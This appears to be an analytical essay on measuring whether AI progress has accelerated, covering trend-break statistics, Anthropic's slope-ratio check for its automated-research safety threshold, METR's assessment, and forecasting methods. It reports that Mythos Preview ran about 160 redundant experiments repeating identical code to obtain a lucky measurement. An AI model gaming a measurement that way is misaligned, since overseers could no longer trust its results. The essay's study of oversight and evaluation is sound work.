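The slope before the break is estimated from six AI models released over two and a half years. Its doubling time has a 95% interval of 6.6 to 54 months, so the size of the acceleration is very uncertain. The interval after the break is narrower, 1.7 to 5.0 months. Jaffe and Sherburn computed these intervals by resampling tasks and runs and choosing the break date again for each resample. The break fell on GPT-5.2's release in only 48% of the resamples and on GPT-5.4's in another 20%. Holding the date fixed would have narrowed the interval after the break to 2.3 to 4.8 months.

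The finding that a break exists was less sensitive to individual choices. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis with a range of changes, and at least 91% of resamples still showed a break in every case but one. Dropping the two newest AI models lowered the figure to 82%. These results ease concerns about the choice of tasks and reference points, but not about the small number of AI models.

A large sup-F is evidence against a single line, but it doesn't show that two lines are the right replacement. The single line's residuals were positive at both ends and negative in the middle, as they would also be if the true trend were a smooth upward curve. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't compare their two lines with such a curve. Because their lines don't have to meet, the test can't distinguish a jump from a change in slope. The multiplier was 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.28 for GPT-5.2, which came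 out less than three weeks later. A line with a bend but no jump gave a similar doubling time after the break, 2.5 months, so the finding of faster growth doesn't depend on allowing a jump.

The test also allows only one break. If progress sped up in 2024 and again in late 2025, the test would have to treat the two changes as one. Boldea and Hall describe methods that test for additional breaks in sequence, usually up to five, but seventeen AI models are too few for these methods. Because the single-break test requires at least three AI models on each side of the break, it also can't detect a change that affects only the newest two.

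Even if a break is real, we can't infer much from it about how long the new rate will last. Abdikhadir points out that a forecast from a broken line depends heavily on the line's last segment, and advises against using breaks near the end of a series. TasteVal's later segment contains most of the AI models but covers only about the last quarter of the period.

Jaffe and Sherburn show how much a forecast can depend on that segment. When they replaced Kokotajlo's figure of about 8 ECI points per doubling in the AI Futures Model with the later slope of 4.6 points per doubling, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and state that it assumes the new rate continues. The break test can't check that assumption. The 95% interval for the later slope runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, so the data don't rule out Kokotajlo's figure.

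## Anthropic's slope ratio as a safety measure

Since April 2026, Anthropic has fitted a broken line to the scores of its own AI models to check whether progress has sped up, and used the result as evidence in a safety decision. If progress has sped up, Anthropic also has to work out why, because its policy treats a speed-up caused by AI differently from one caused by hiring or better ideas.

### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

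The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its AI models. Version 3.1 of the policy sets a threshold for automated research, which is described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling the pace, for reasons related to the automation of AI research.

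The danger is a feedback loop in which AI models speed up research, which produces better models sooner, and those speed up research further. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in this loop, before the acceleration becomes extreme. If the company doubled its pace only by hiring more people or buying more chips, it wouldn't cross the threshold. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development and to have made its AI much harder to steal by the time it crosses the threshold.

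Anthropic turned to trend lines partly because its older tests had stopped working. It used to give AI models a suite of research tasks, and failing them was good evidence that a model couldn't speed up research much. Mythos Preview beat the thresholds for top human performance on every task, as the models just before it had.

Anthropic can also use the slope to rule out a large effect of AI on the pace of research. If AI had doubled that pace, overall progress should have sped up, so a steady trend makes an AI-driven acceleration unlikely. This reasoning is sound unless something else slowed down at the same time. For instance, if growth in computing power had slowed, AI could be contributing a lot while the trend stayed straight. A bend in the trend is much weaker evidence about AI's effect, because many other things can cause one.

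Anthropic now considers the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company disclosed this on 10 November 2026 in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing. Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says that this model hasn't met the threshold, but that the assessment is uncertain.

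### Nine records and three breakpoints

Anthropic measures its slope on the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which uses the same statistical method as Epoch AI's public index. The AECI covers about 300 AI models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the external ones, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

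Anthropic takes the best-scoring configuration of each of its own models, drops any model that didn't set a record, and fits a broken line to the rest. It repeats the calculation with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, rather than searching for the best break date. The slope ratio ranges from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

Much of that range comes from the length of the late segment. Suppose that the old trend rises by b points a year, that the late segment starts on the old line, and that the newest model is e points above that line T years later. Then

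slope ratio = 1 + e/(bT)

Anthropic published values for b and e when it released its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. The line through the eight records up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above it. The table shows the formula's results for those values. They only approximate Anthropic's fit because the formula leaves out any models in the middle of the late segment.

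| Start of the late segment | Length | Slope ratio | Effect of a 3-point error on the late slope | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2 months | 3.6 | 18 points a year | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.4 months | 2.2 | 8 points a year | 0.6 |
| Six months before Mythos Preview | 6 months | 1.9 | 6 points a year | 0.4 |

One high score therefore produces ratios from 1.9 to 3.6, most of the way across Anthropic's range, without any change in the evidence.

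The latest breakpoint gives the largest ratio and the least certain. Only 61 days separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so a 3-point error in the difference between their scores changes the slope by 3/0.167, or 18 points per year, which is more than the entire old slope. No other model comes after the break, so the late line passes exactly through Mythos Preview's score, leaving no scatter from which to estimate the error. That score is unusually uncertain because most of Anthropic's benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, and few can measure its level precisely.

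It is more natural to test whether the newest score is too high for the old line. With eight evenly spaced records and one more at the next step, a 95% prediction interval extends about 3.1 times the typical scatter on either side of the line, so a lead of 5.8 points falls outside it if the scatter is below 1.9 points. Anthropic describes its historical trend as steady, so Mythos Preview's score probably falls outside the interval, although the test assumes that this score is as precise as the others. A score outside the interval would show only that one model was unusually good.

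### Testing the bend

Anthropic computed error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These bars are probably too short because, as in the LessWrong refits of METR's data, each refit reuses 80% of the evidence. The refits also use only benchmarks that Anthropic already tracks, and Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty because a different reasonable selection could emphasise or hide Mythos Preview's strengths.

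Anthropic ran separate ablations that removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of AI models, and it describes the slope ratio as relatively stable. But the card concludes that the size of the bend varies significantly with the data and method. Both can be true if the ratio always stays above 1 but varies widely. That would be good evidence of some acceleration, but poor evidence about whether the ratio had reached 2.

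The walk-forward analysis is the most useful of the checks. Anthropic refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This could easily happen, because Anthropic always tests its newest and least certain score, and scores shift later as harder benchmarks arrive. If past models regularly produced ratios of 2 or 3 that later faded, the Mythos Preview result would mean little. The card gives no ratios from this analysis, so readers can't judge how unusual the result was.

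### Anthropic's reasons for not crediting AI

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward, but gave four reasons for concluding that AI hadn't doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to human research. In interviews, the researchers involved said they had made the advances without significant help from the weaker AI models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details are sensitive. Interviews are better at showing who had an idea than whether faster coding let the team test twice as many ideas before finding one that worked. Still, this reason has held up fairly well. METR, which later saw much more of the evidence, also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025.

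Another reason was timing. A slope that ends at Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI contribution came from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own effect on research could appear only in its successors. This reasoning is correct, but it exposes a serious problem with the slope ratio as a safety measure, because the threshold should trigger early and the slope can show a model's effect only after its successors exist. Anthropic's November determination avoided this delay by relying on expected future models.

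The argument about productivity is easier to check with numbers. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI (the geometric mean of a wide range of answers). Anthropic argued that this adds up to less than a doubling of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift. If progress is proportional to researcher output raised to a power ε, then

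40^ε = 2, so ε = ln 2/ln 40 = 0.19

and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3 times. The conclusion is sensitive to ε. At ε = 0.5, the same survey answer would imply exactly a doubling.

The survey answer is also uncertain. Kwa (2026) started from the more objective finding that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his modelling. In any case, the estimate concerns researchers' output, and at ε = 0.19, doubling that output speeds up progress by only 14%.

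Anthropic's last reason was that early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview turned out to be overstated. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection effect, because it followed up claims that AI had contributed a lot but not cases in which staff might have overlooked its contribution. Both these follow-ups and the productivity survey concern work done with Mythos Preview, so neither is evidence about what caused the bend leading up to that model. Of the four reasons, only the interviews offer an explanation of the bend.

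Anthropic relied less on the slope than on its staff's extensive use of Mythos Preview to conclude that the model hadn't reached the threshold. The model didn't seem close to replacing them. In one example, it ran about 160 further experiments after an optimisation task, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model with such weaknesses could dramatically speed up research by being very good at narrower tasks.

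A month later, an outside review by METR (2026) criticized similar reasoning in an earlier Anthropic risk report, arguing that the company was overlooking a possible large speed-up before full automation. The review also found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and framing. By October, most of the contribution METR found from AI at Anthropic came from helping human researchers, the route Anthropic had considered unlikely in April.

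### A jump from a larger model

Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the old line, within its normal error. It also scored below Mythos Preview, so it didn't set a record and had no effect on the slope ratio.

Critics took this as evidence that nothing lasting had changed. Leaked information placed Mythos Preview in a new class of models larger than Opus. If so, its extra 5.8 points, or about five months of progress at the old rate, could be a one-time gain from training a bigger model. Progress would then continue at 13.6 points a year from a higher level. A frontier series omits some of the evidence for this view because it excludes any later, smaller model that falls back to the old line.

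But Opus 4.7 was also weak evidence against a speed-up. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally only since 24 February, which left little time for it to affect the research behind a model released that spring. Some commenters also suspected that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's outputs. If so, Opus 4.7's place on the old trend line would depend on the model whose importance was in dispute.

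Later records can separate the two explanations. If there was a one-time jump, they should run parallel to the old line. If the slope has doubled, they should pull away from it by another 13.6 points a year, so the gap would grow from 5.8 points to 12.6 in six months.

The later scores favoured a steeper slope. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 raised the figure to about 1.7. These numbers alone can't rule out a jump, because a line fitted across a jump is too steep. More scores from after Mythos Preview help rule one out, including scores from AI models Anthropic hadn't released.

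### METR's estimate with the unreleased models

METR got access to those scores and worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that Anthropic's models had improved on the AECI since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of earlier progress in one year.

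In Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explains that the new estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because it includes AI models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists their codenames and when they finished training: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October.

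Leaving out the internal models affects the apparent shape of the trend as well as the ratio. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single step at Mythos Preview, with no other change in the rate. The internal models make that hard to maintain. Outside analysts therefore lack scores from the period that matters most, and the problem may get worse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. If the pause lasts, the company's public trend will flatten regardless of its internal progress.

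Adding internal models would also make the recent slope too steep if the analyst dated them by the end of training but dated public models by release. At 29 points a year, roughly the recent slope on METR's chart, dating a model two months earlier puts it almost 5 points higher relative to the trend.

The ratio also depends on other choices, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 in METR's alternative analyses. When METR included AI models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. If the recent slope is the same in that fit, the earlier slope must be about 36% higher than in the Anthropic-only fit. METR suggests that the Anthropic-only ratio may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

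After weighing this evidence, most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised by a true ratio near 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the 95% interval because the interval covers only statistical error in one analysis, and the staff still disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. The result surprised METR, which had expected diminishing returns to make a large acceleration difficult.

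dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried combining the rival explanations. Using versions of METR's chart redrawn by Claude Opus 5.5, the author fitted a jump at Mythos Preview together with a change of slope. This matched the points well, with a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If the faster slope began ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio was 1.69. The author agrees with METR that a jump alone doesn't fit.

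With so few points, a combined fit can describe the data in several ways, so a good fit isn't strong evidence that a jump happened. But it shows how much the ratio depends on the shape of the curve. Allowing a jump lowers the acceleration from 90% to about 65%, which is well within METR's judged range and short of a clear doubling. The author suspected that progress had been about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old rate.

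However, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which seems to conflict with a jump from a larger model. If Mythos Preview was simply much larger, its training compute should stand out. To reconcile the two, the author suggests that Mythos Preview was on Anthropic's compute trend, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it.

### What caused the faster rate

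METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Rodriguez summarises the reasoning as being that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted.

A single breakthrough would cause only a level shift, so this argument counts against a breakthrough as the explanation. It counts less against hiring, because hiring can continue for years. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers at Anthropic is growing 1.5- to 2-fold a year, and notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as a major factor. One researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, which is described only as a factor other than AI.

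The surveys are also consistent with a large role for AI, though METR treats them as very weak evidence. In informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. The respondents put little effort into their answers, and the whole company doesn't speed up by the same factor as individual staff. With the ε of 0.19 implied by Anthropic's estimate in April, a 12-fold uplift speeds up progress by about 1.6 times. This is close to METR's guess of 80% of a 90% acceleration, which is 72%, or a factor of 1.7. Neither input is reliable enough for this agreement to count as confirmation.

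Another possible cause is reasoning training. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, argues that the 2024 break in the public ECI reflected a speed-up at OpenAI, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. In this account, each company sped up once, as it scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic did so later. The late-2025 break is visible in the public ECI, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's benchmarks or unreleased models.

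This explains why the whole industry hasn't sped up twice, and why METR's ratio is lower with all developers included, since the industry's earlier slope already contains OpenAI's speed-up. METR also warns that it could be overestimating the acceleration if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. However, METR had access to internal data on reinforcement learning and its computing power, and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI.

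If scaled-up reasoning training caused the break, Anthropic's slope should stay roughly constant and later fall as that scaling gets harder. If AI assistance is the main cause, the slope should keep rising as the AI models improve, and other companies that use coding agents heavily should speed up again too. TasteVal's break in December 2025 can't show which explanation is right, because most of the AI models after it are Anthropic's.

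Outsiders can't settle the question with METR's evidence either. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose when they depended on redacted information, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even full access might not settle the question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to fit it together.

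### A threshold inside the error bars

By August 2026, Anthropic's estimates were close to the threshold. Its public risk report that month acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a more equivocal private version. The private report's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

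If the slope ratio is estimated at 1.97 with an error of even 0.3, the true value is almost as likely to be above 2 as below it, but "less than two" makes the result sound more certain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

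METR's November figures also leave it unclear whether the threshold has been crossed. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, but it measures the total speed-up, while the policy counts only the part caused by AI. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, the total factor would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to account for a doubling. That is above METR's central estimate but well inside its judged range. Since the policy gives a doubling only as an example of dramatic acceleration, a factor of 1.7 might qualify too. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

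Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, although it was hard to say by how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement in full. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that revealing them could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its rate of progress.

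The determination of 10 November followed within a week. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic now bars any new frontier model from research on future models for its first 14 days, apart from safety work, and that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The slope ratio can't help anyone decide what to do at the end of such a wait, because at 29 points a year the trend rises by only about 1 point in 14 days. Any speedup in research from the new model will first appear in its successors' scores.

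## How to choose and report a trend model

Anthropic's and METR's slope ratios both varied widely with the choice of breakpoint and data. Every trend estimate involves choices like these. An analyst can make most of them before seeing the results, and can report how much the estimate depends on the remaining ones.

### A procedure

1. State the question. The current rate depends mostly on the newest scores. A forecast for next year also depends on the latest level, and a distant date depends on how the slope will change, which the record barely constrains. A curve that answers one of these well may answer another badly.

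2. Fix the scale, the AI models and the candidate curves before looking at any fits. Rates of progress mean something only on a scale with equal intervals, and ratios also need a true zero. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* gives the example of temperature: 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C. An analyst who is free to vary all three choices can usually find some combination that shows an acceleration. Most analysts have already seen the chart, of course, but they can still write their choices down and apply them unchanged to the next few releases.

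3. Always include a single line and a broken line. The single line shows what the extra parameters buy, and the broken line is the simplest candidate in which the current rate can differ from the average. It's worth adding a smooth curve, in case the rate changed gradually, and at least one curve that can slow down.

4. Compare the candidates by a criterion suited to the question. For "has the rate changed?", use BIC or a simulated break test, with an allowance for having searched for the date. For a near forecast, use AICc or the error on later data, measured at the distance of the real forecast. No criterion can settle a distant date, so the analyst has to argue for a shape on other grounds.

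5. Refit with points removed. Dropping each AI model in turn shows whether one score drives the result, and dropping a whole developer or benchmark family tests for errors that several scores share. The newest score needs its own check. In the ten-point example, removing it moves the quadratic's two-year forecast from 204 to 210, while the broken line's stays at about 188 or 189.

6. Report every candidate that remains close. A gap of 6 on an information criterion leaves the worse candidate with 5% of the leader's support, which is a reasonable cut-off. Choosing one winner hides the disagreement between curves, and for long forecasts that disagreement is often the largest source of uncertainty.

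### Weights for combining models

An analyst can also average the surviving forecasts. If Δᵢ is candidate i's score on AICc or BIC minus the best candidate's score, its weight is

wᵢ = e^(−Δᵢ/2) / Σ e^(−Δⱼ/2)

The division makes the weights add up to 1. In the ten-point example, the single line's BIC is 21.0 higher than the broken line's, so its weight relative to the broken line is e^(−10.5), or about 0.00003. Its AICc is 10.6 higher, which gives a relative weight of 0.005. The table gives the weights among all three candidates, with 95% intervals. The intervals assume independent errors and, for the broken line, a known break date.

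| | Single line | Broken line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by BIC | 0.00002 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Weight by AICc | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Slope at t = 9 | 6.3 (5.4–7.2) | 8.1 (7.5–8.7) | 10.0 (8.7–11.2) |
| Score at t = 13 | 177 (166–189) | 188 (183–193) | 204 (194–213) |

BIC and AICc both give the single line almost no weight, but they weight the broken line and the quadratic differently. The weighted forecast for t = 13 is 193 by BIC and 203 by AICc. The intervals for the broken line and the quadratic don't overlap, because each is calculated as if its model had the right shape. To combine them, an analyst should mix the two forecast distributions instead of averaging the ends of the intervals. With the BIC weights, the mixture gives a 95% interval of about 184 to 210.

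Weights like these overstate confidence when every candidate is wrong, because they add up to 1 however badly the candidates fit. A weighted average also can't fall outside the range of the forecasts it combines. None of the three curves above can slow down after t = 9, so no set of weights will produce a forecast of a slowdown.

Correlated errors also exaggerate the difference between the weights, because the formula treats each score as independent evidence. If the ten scores held only as much information as five independent ones, the BIC gap between the single line and the broken line would shrink from 21.0 to 9.6. The single line's relative weight would rise to 0.008, about 300 times as high. The broken line would still rank first, but the ranking could easily reverse if the two models were closer to begin with.

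Giving equal weight to the candidates that remain close is a reasonable alternative. Forecasting researchers have often found that simple averages predict about as well as averages with estimated weights, because estimating the weights adds error. Here an equal mix of the broken line and the quadratic gives 196.

### Allowing for the next break

None of these forecasts allows for another change in the rate, though an analyst who argues that the rate changed once should expect that it could change again. A broken line extends its last slope indefinitely, and its forecast interval covers only the scatter in the data and the error in the fitted constants.

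Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough starting probability. If something happened in s of n past years, the rule puts its chance next year at (s + 1)/(n + 2). After six years without a break, the chance of another year without one is 7/8. If that year passes, the chance for the year after is 8/9. So

P(break within two years) = 1 − (7/8)(8/9) = 2/9 ≈ 22%

If the record instead has seven years and one break, the chance of no break is 7/9 in the first year and 8/10 in the second:

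P(break within two years) = 1 − (7/9)(8/10) = 34/90 ≈ 38%

Over five years, the same calculation gives 42% for the unbroken record and 64% for the record with one break.

The rule assumes that the chance of a break is the same every year, that years are independent and that, before any data, every value of that chance was equally likely. Counting in months instead of years makes little difference (25% and 39% over two years). What counts as a break matters more, since an analyst who sees breaks in both 2024 and 2025 would get 53%. The rule also doesn't predict the direction or size of the next break, or account for known causes. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, argued in early 2026 that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing costs. Anyone who finds that convincing has reason to go above 38% and put more of the probability on a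 slowdown.

An analyst can include future breaks in a forecast by simulating many futures. Each simulation randomly draws whether a break happens, when it happens, and how much it changes the slope, perhaps using slope ratios from past breaks in technology trends. In the ten-point example, suppose a break comes a year after the last score. The broken line's two-year forecast falls from 188 to 180 if the break halves the slope and rises to 204 if it doubles the slope, and both forecasts are outside the interval of 183 to 193.

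### How much old data to keep

M. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that including some data from before a break can give a better forecast than fitting a line only to the data after it. The older data bias the forecast towards the old slope but also make it less noisy, so including some of them can reduce the total error when the break is small or recent.

The ten-point example shows the trade-off. Let σ be the typical scatter of one score. For a forecast four steps ahead, noise in the fitted line gives an error of about 3.6σ with the last three scores, 1.6σ with the last six and 1.0σ with all ten. If the break date is known, dropping the four scores before it reduces the total error when

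slope ratio > 1 + 0.13σ

where σ is in points and 0.13 comes from this example's early slope and spacing. The scatter around the broken line is about 1.1 points, so dropping the old scores helps if the ratio is above 1.14. The fitted ratio is 2.1, which makes this an easy decision. With a scatter of 3 points, the threshold would be about 1.4. Several of the estimated slope ratios for AI progress are close to that, and their break dates are uncertain too.

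Averaging forecasts over several windows works best when the analyst suspects a break but can't defend any particular date for it. The analyst fits a straight line to the last three scores, then to the last four, and so on back to the whole record, and averages the forecasts. Pesaran and Andreas Pick reported in 2011 that this gave smaller errors than a single window for all but the smallest breaks. In the example, the forecasts for t = 13 fall from 190.5 with three scores to 177 with ten, and the average is 185. That is probably too low if the break is as clear as it looks, since half of the windows include scores from before it.

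A level shift needs a different correction. If the last few scores all lie above the line, a forecaster can add their average residual to the forecast, which moves the starting point without changing the slope. Using only the newest residual makes the forecast respond faster to the shift but adds all of that score's noise, including any luck that helped it set a record.

### A checklist for evaluators

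A reader should be able to redo the comparison and disagree with specific choices. That requires the following:

- The scores, release dates and code. After Anthropic's redactions, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports, Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. If a company can't release the raw scores, it could at least publish the fitted slopes, residuals and number of points.
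- The number of AI models on each side of the break, since a single one can't establish a slope.
- The number of tasks behind the newest scores. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's chart relied on only 14 tasks in a key range of a few hours, and published descriptions showed what kinds of task they were. Most involved cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning engineering, which companies were already training for.
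- How the analyst chose the breakpoint. A date that came from a search needs a test that allows for the search, and a date that came from an outside event needs a reason for choosing that event.
- Separate intervals for the slope and for predictions. A prediction interval must also include the scatter of individual scores, so it is wider. Both should say whether they allow for uncertainty in the break date, the benchmark scores and the shape of the curve.
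- Every excluded AI model, with the reason and the result of putting it back. This includes unreleased models, models that set no record and results where the model cheated.
- What would count against the trend. For instance, an evaluator could promise to reconsider after two records in a row fall below the 90% prediction interval, which would happen by chance about once in 400 times if the errors were independent and the interval accurate.

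Analysts most often leave out the last item. A numerical forecast is a good way to supply it. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate of roughly 2 times therefore left him and his readers with a specific discrepancy to explain.

### From benchmarks to real work

A trend model describes only the tasks behind the scores, however well it is chosen. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every METR task, none involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Time horizons also differ a lot between kinds of work. One of the original paper's main authors at METR estimates that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual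 computer use than for software.

AI companies have begun to publish data from their own offices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own, grouped by how long a person would need:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely by type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents often produced work that looked finished but needed substantial correction.

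In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues from these data that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The METR horizons converted from the models' ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts imply, so the gap is widening.

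The best reply is that AI can improve at the same rate on real work as on the benchmark, even if real work is harder. If it is always 33 times harder, the two trends are parallel lines on a logarithmic scale. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this in METR's data. They scored longer tasks for 16 features of messy real work. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks than length alone predicted, but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. This is weak evidence, though, because the average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

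Some of the gap may also come from how people measure task length. METR times skilled professionals who are new to the task, while someone who knows the codebase can be much faster. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to 10, which would leave gaps of about 3x and 4x.

His point about growth depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for OpenAI's two groups, and drawing a logistic curve through each month's pair of success rates, gives:

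| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four success rates therefore show fast growth at 50% and slow growth at 80%. The 80% figures are much less reliable because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes. METR's own curve behaved in the same odd way for Claude Opus 4.6. Naam may have also used success rates on shorter tasks, which would make his estimate more reliable than this one.

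The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as benchmark scores would suggest. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14. At five points per doubling, 16.4 points a year is a doubling every 3.7 months.

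Both growth rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to give agents, and OpenAI warns that changes in that choice may account for part of the improvement. The figures overstate progress if researchers learned what agents are good at and gave them more of that work, but understate it if researchers responded to better agents by giving them harder and vaguer tasks. Because results vary widely between types of task, a modest change in the mix could move the average by several points.

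The effect on a forecast depends on how reliable the work must be. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, 18 times the workplace figure of 2.2 hours. If the workplace horizon doubled every 5 months, it would reach 40 hours about 21 months later, which would delay forecasts based on METR's chart without overturning them. At 80% reliability, where growth is slow, closing a 33-fold gap would take nearly eight years. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon shouldn't be read as the length of task an office can hand over to AI. METR's author agrees, and notes that some work needs success rates of 98% or more before it is worth automating. But the data so far don't establish that real-world progress is slow.

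Better workplace measurements could narrow this range. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how researchers spend their time and, with more effort, run randomised comparisons of human and AI performance. METR's author similarly says that converting horizons into research speed-ups requires knowing how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and rewriting. Companies could also save a fixed sample of real research tasks and rerun it with every new AI model. Changes in the mix of tasks would then no longer affect the trend, although the sample would slowly become another benchmark.
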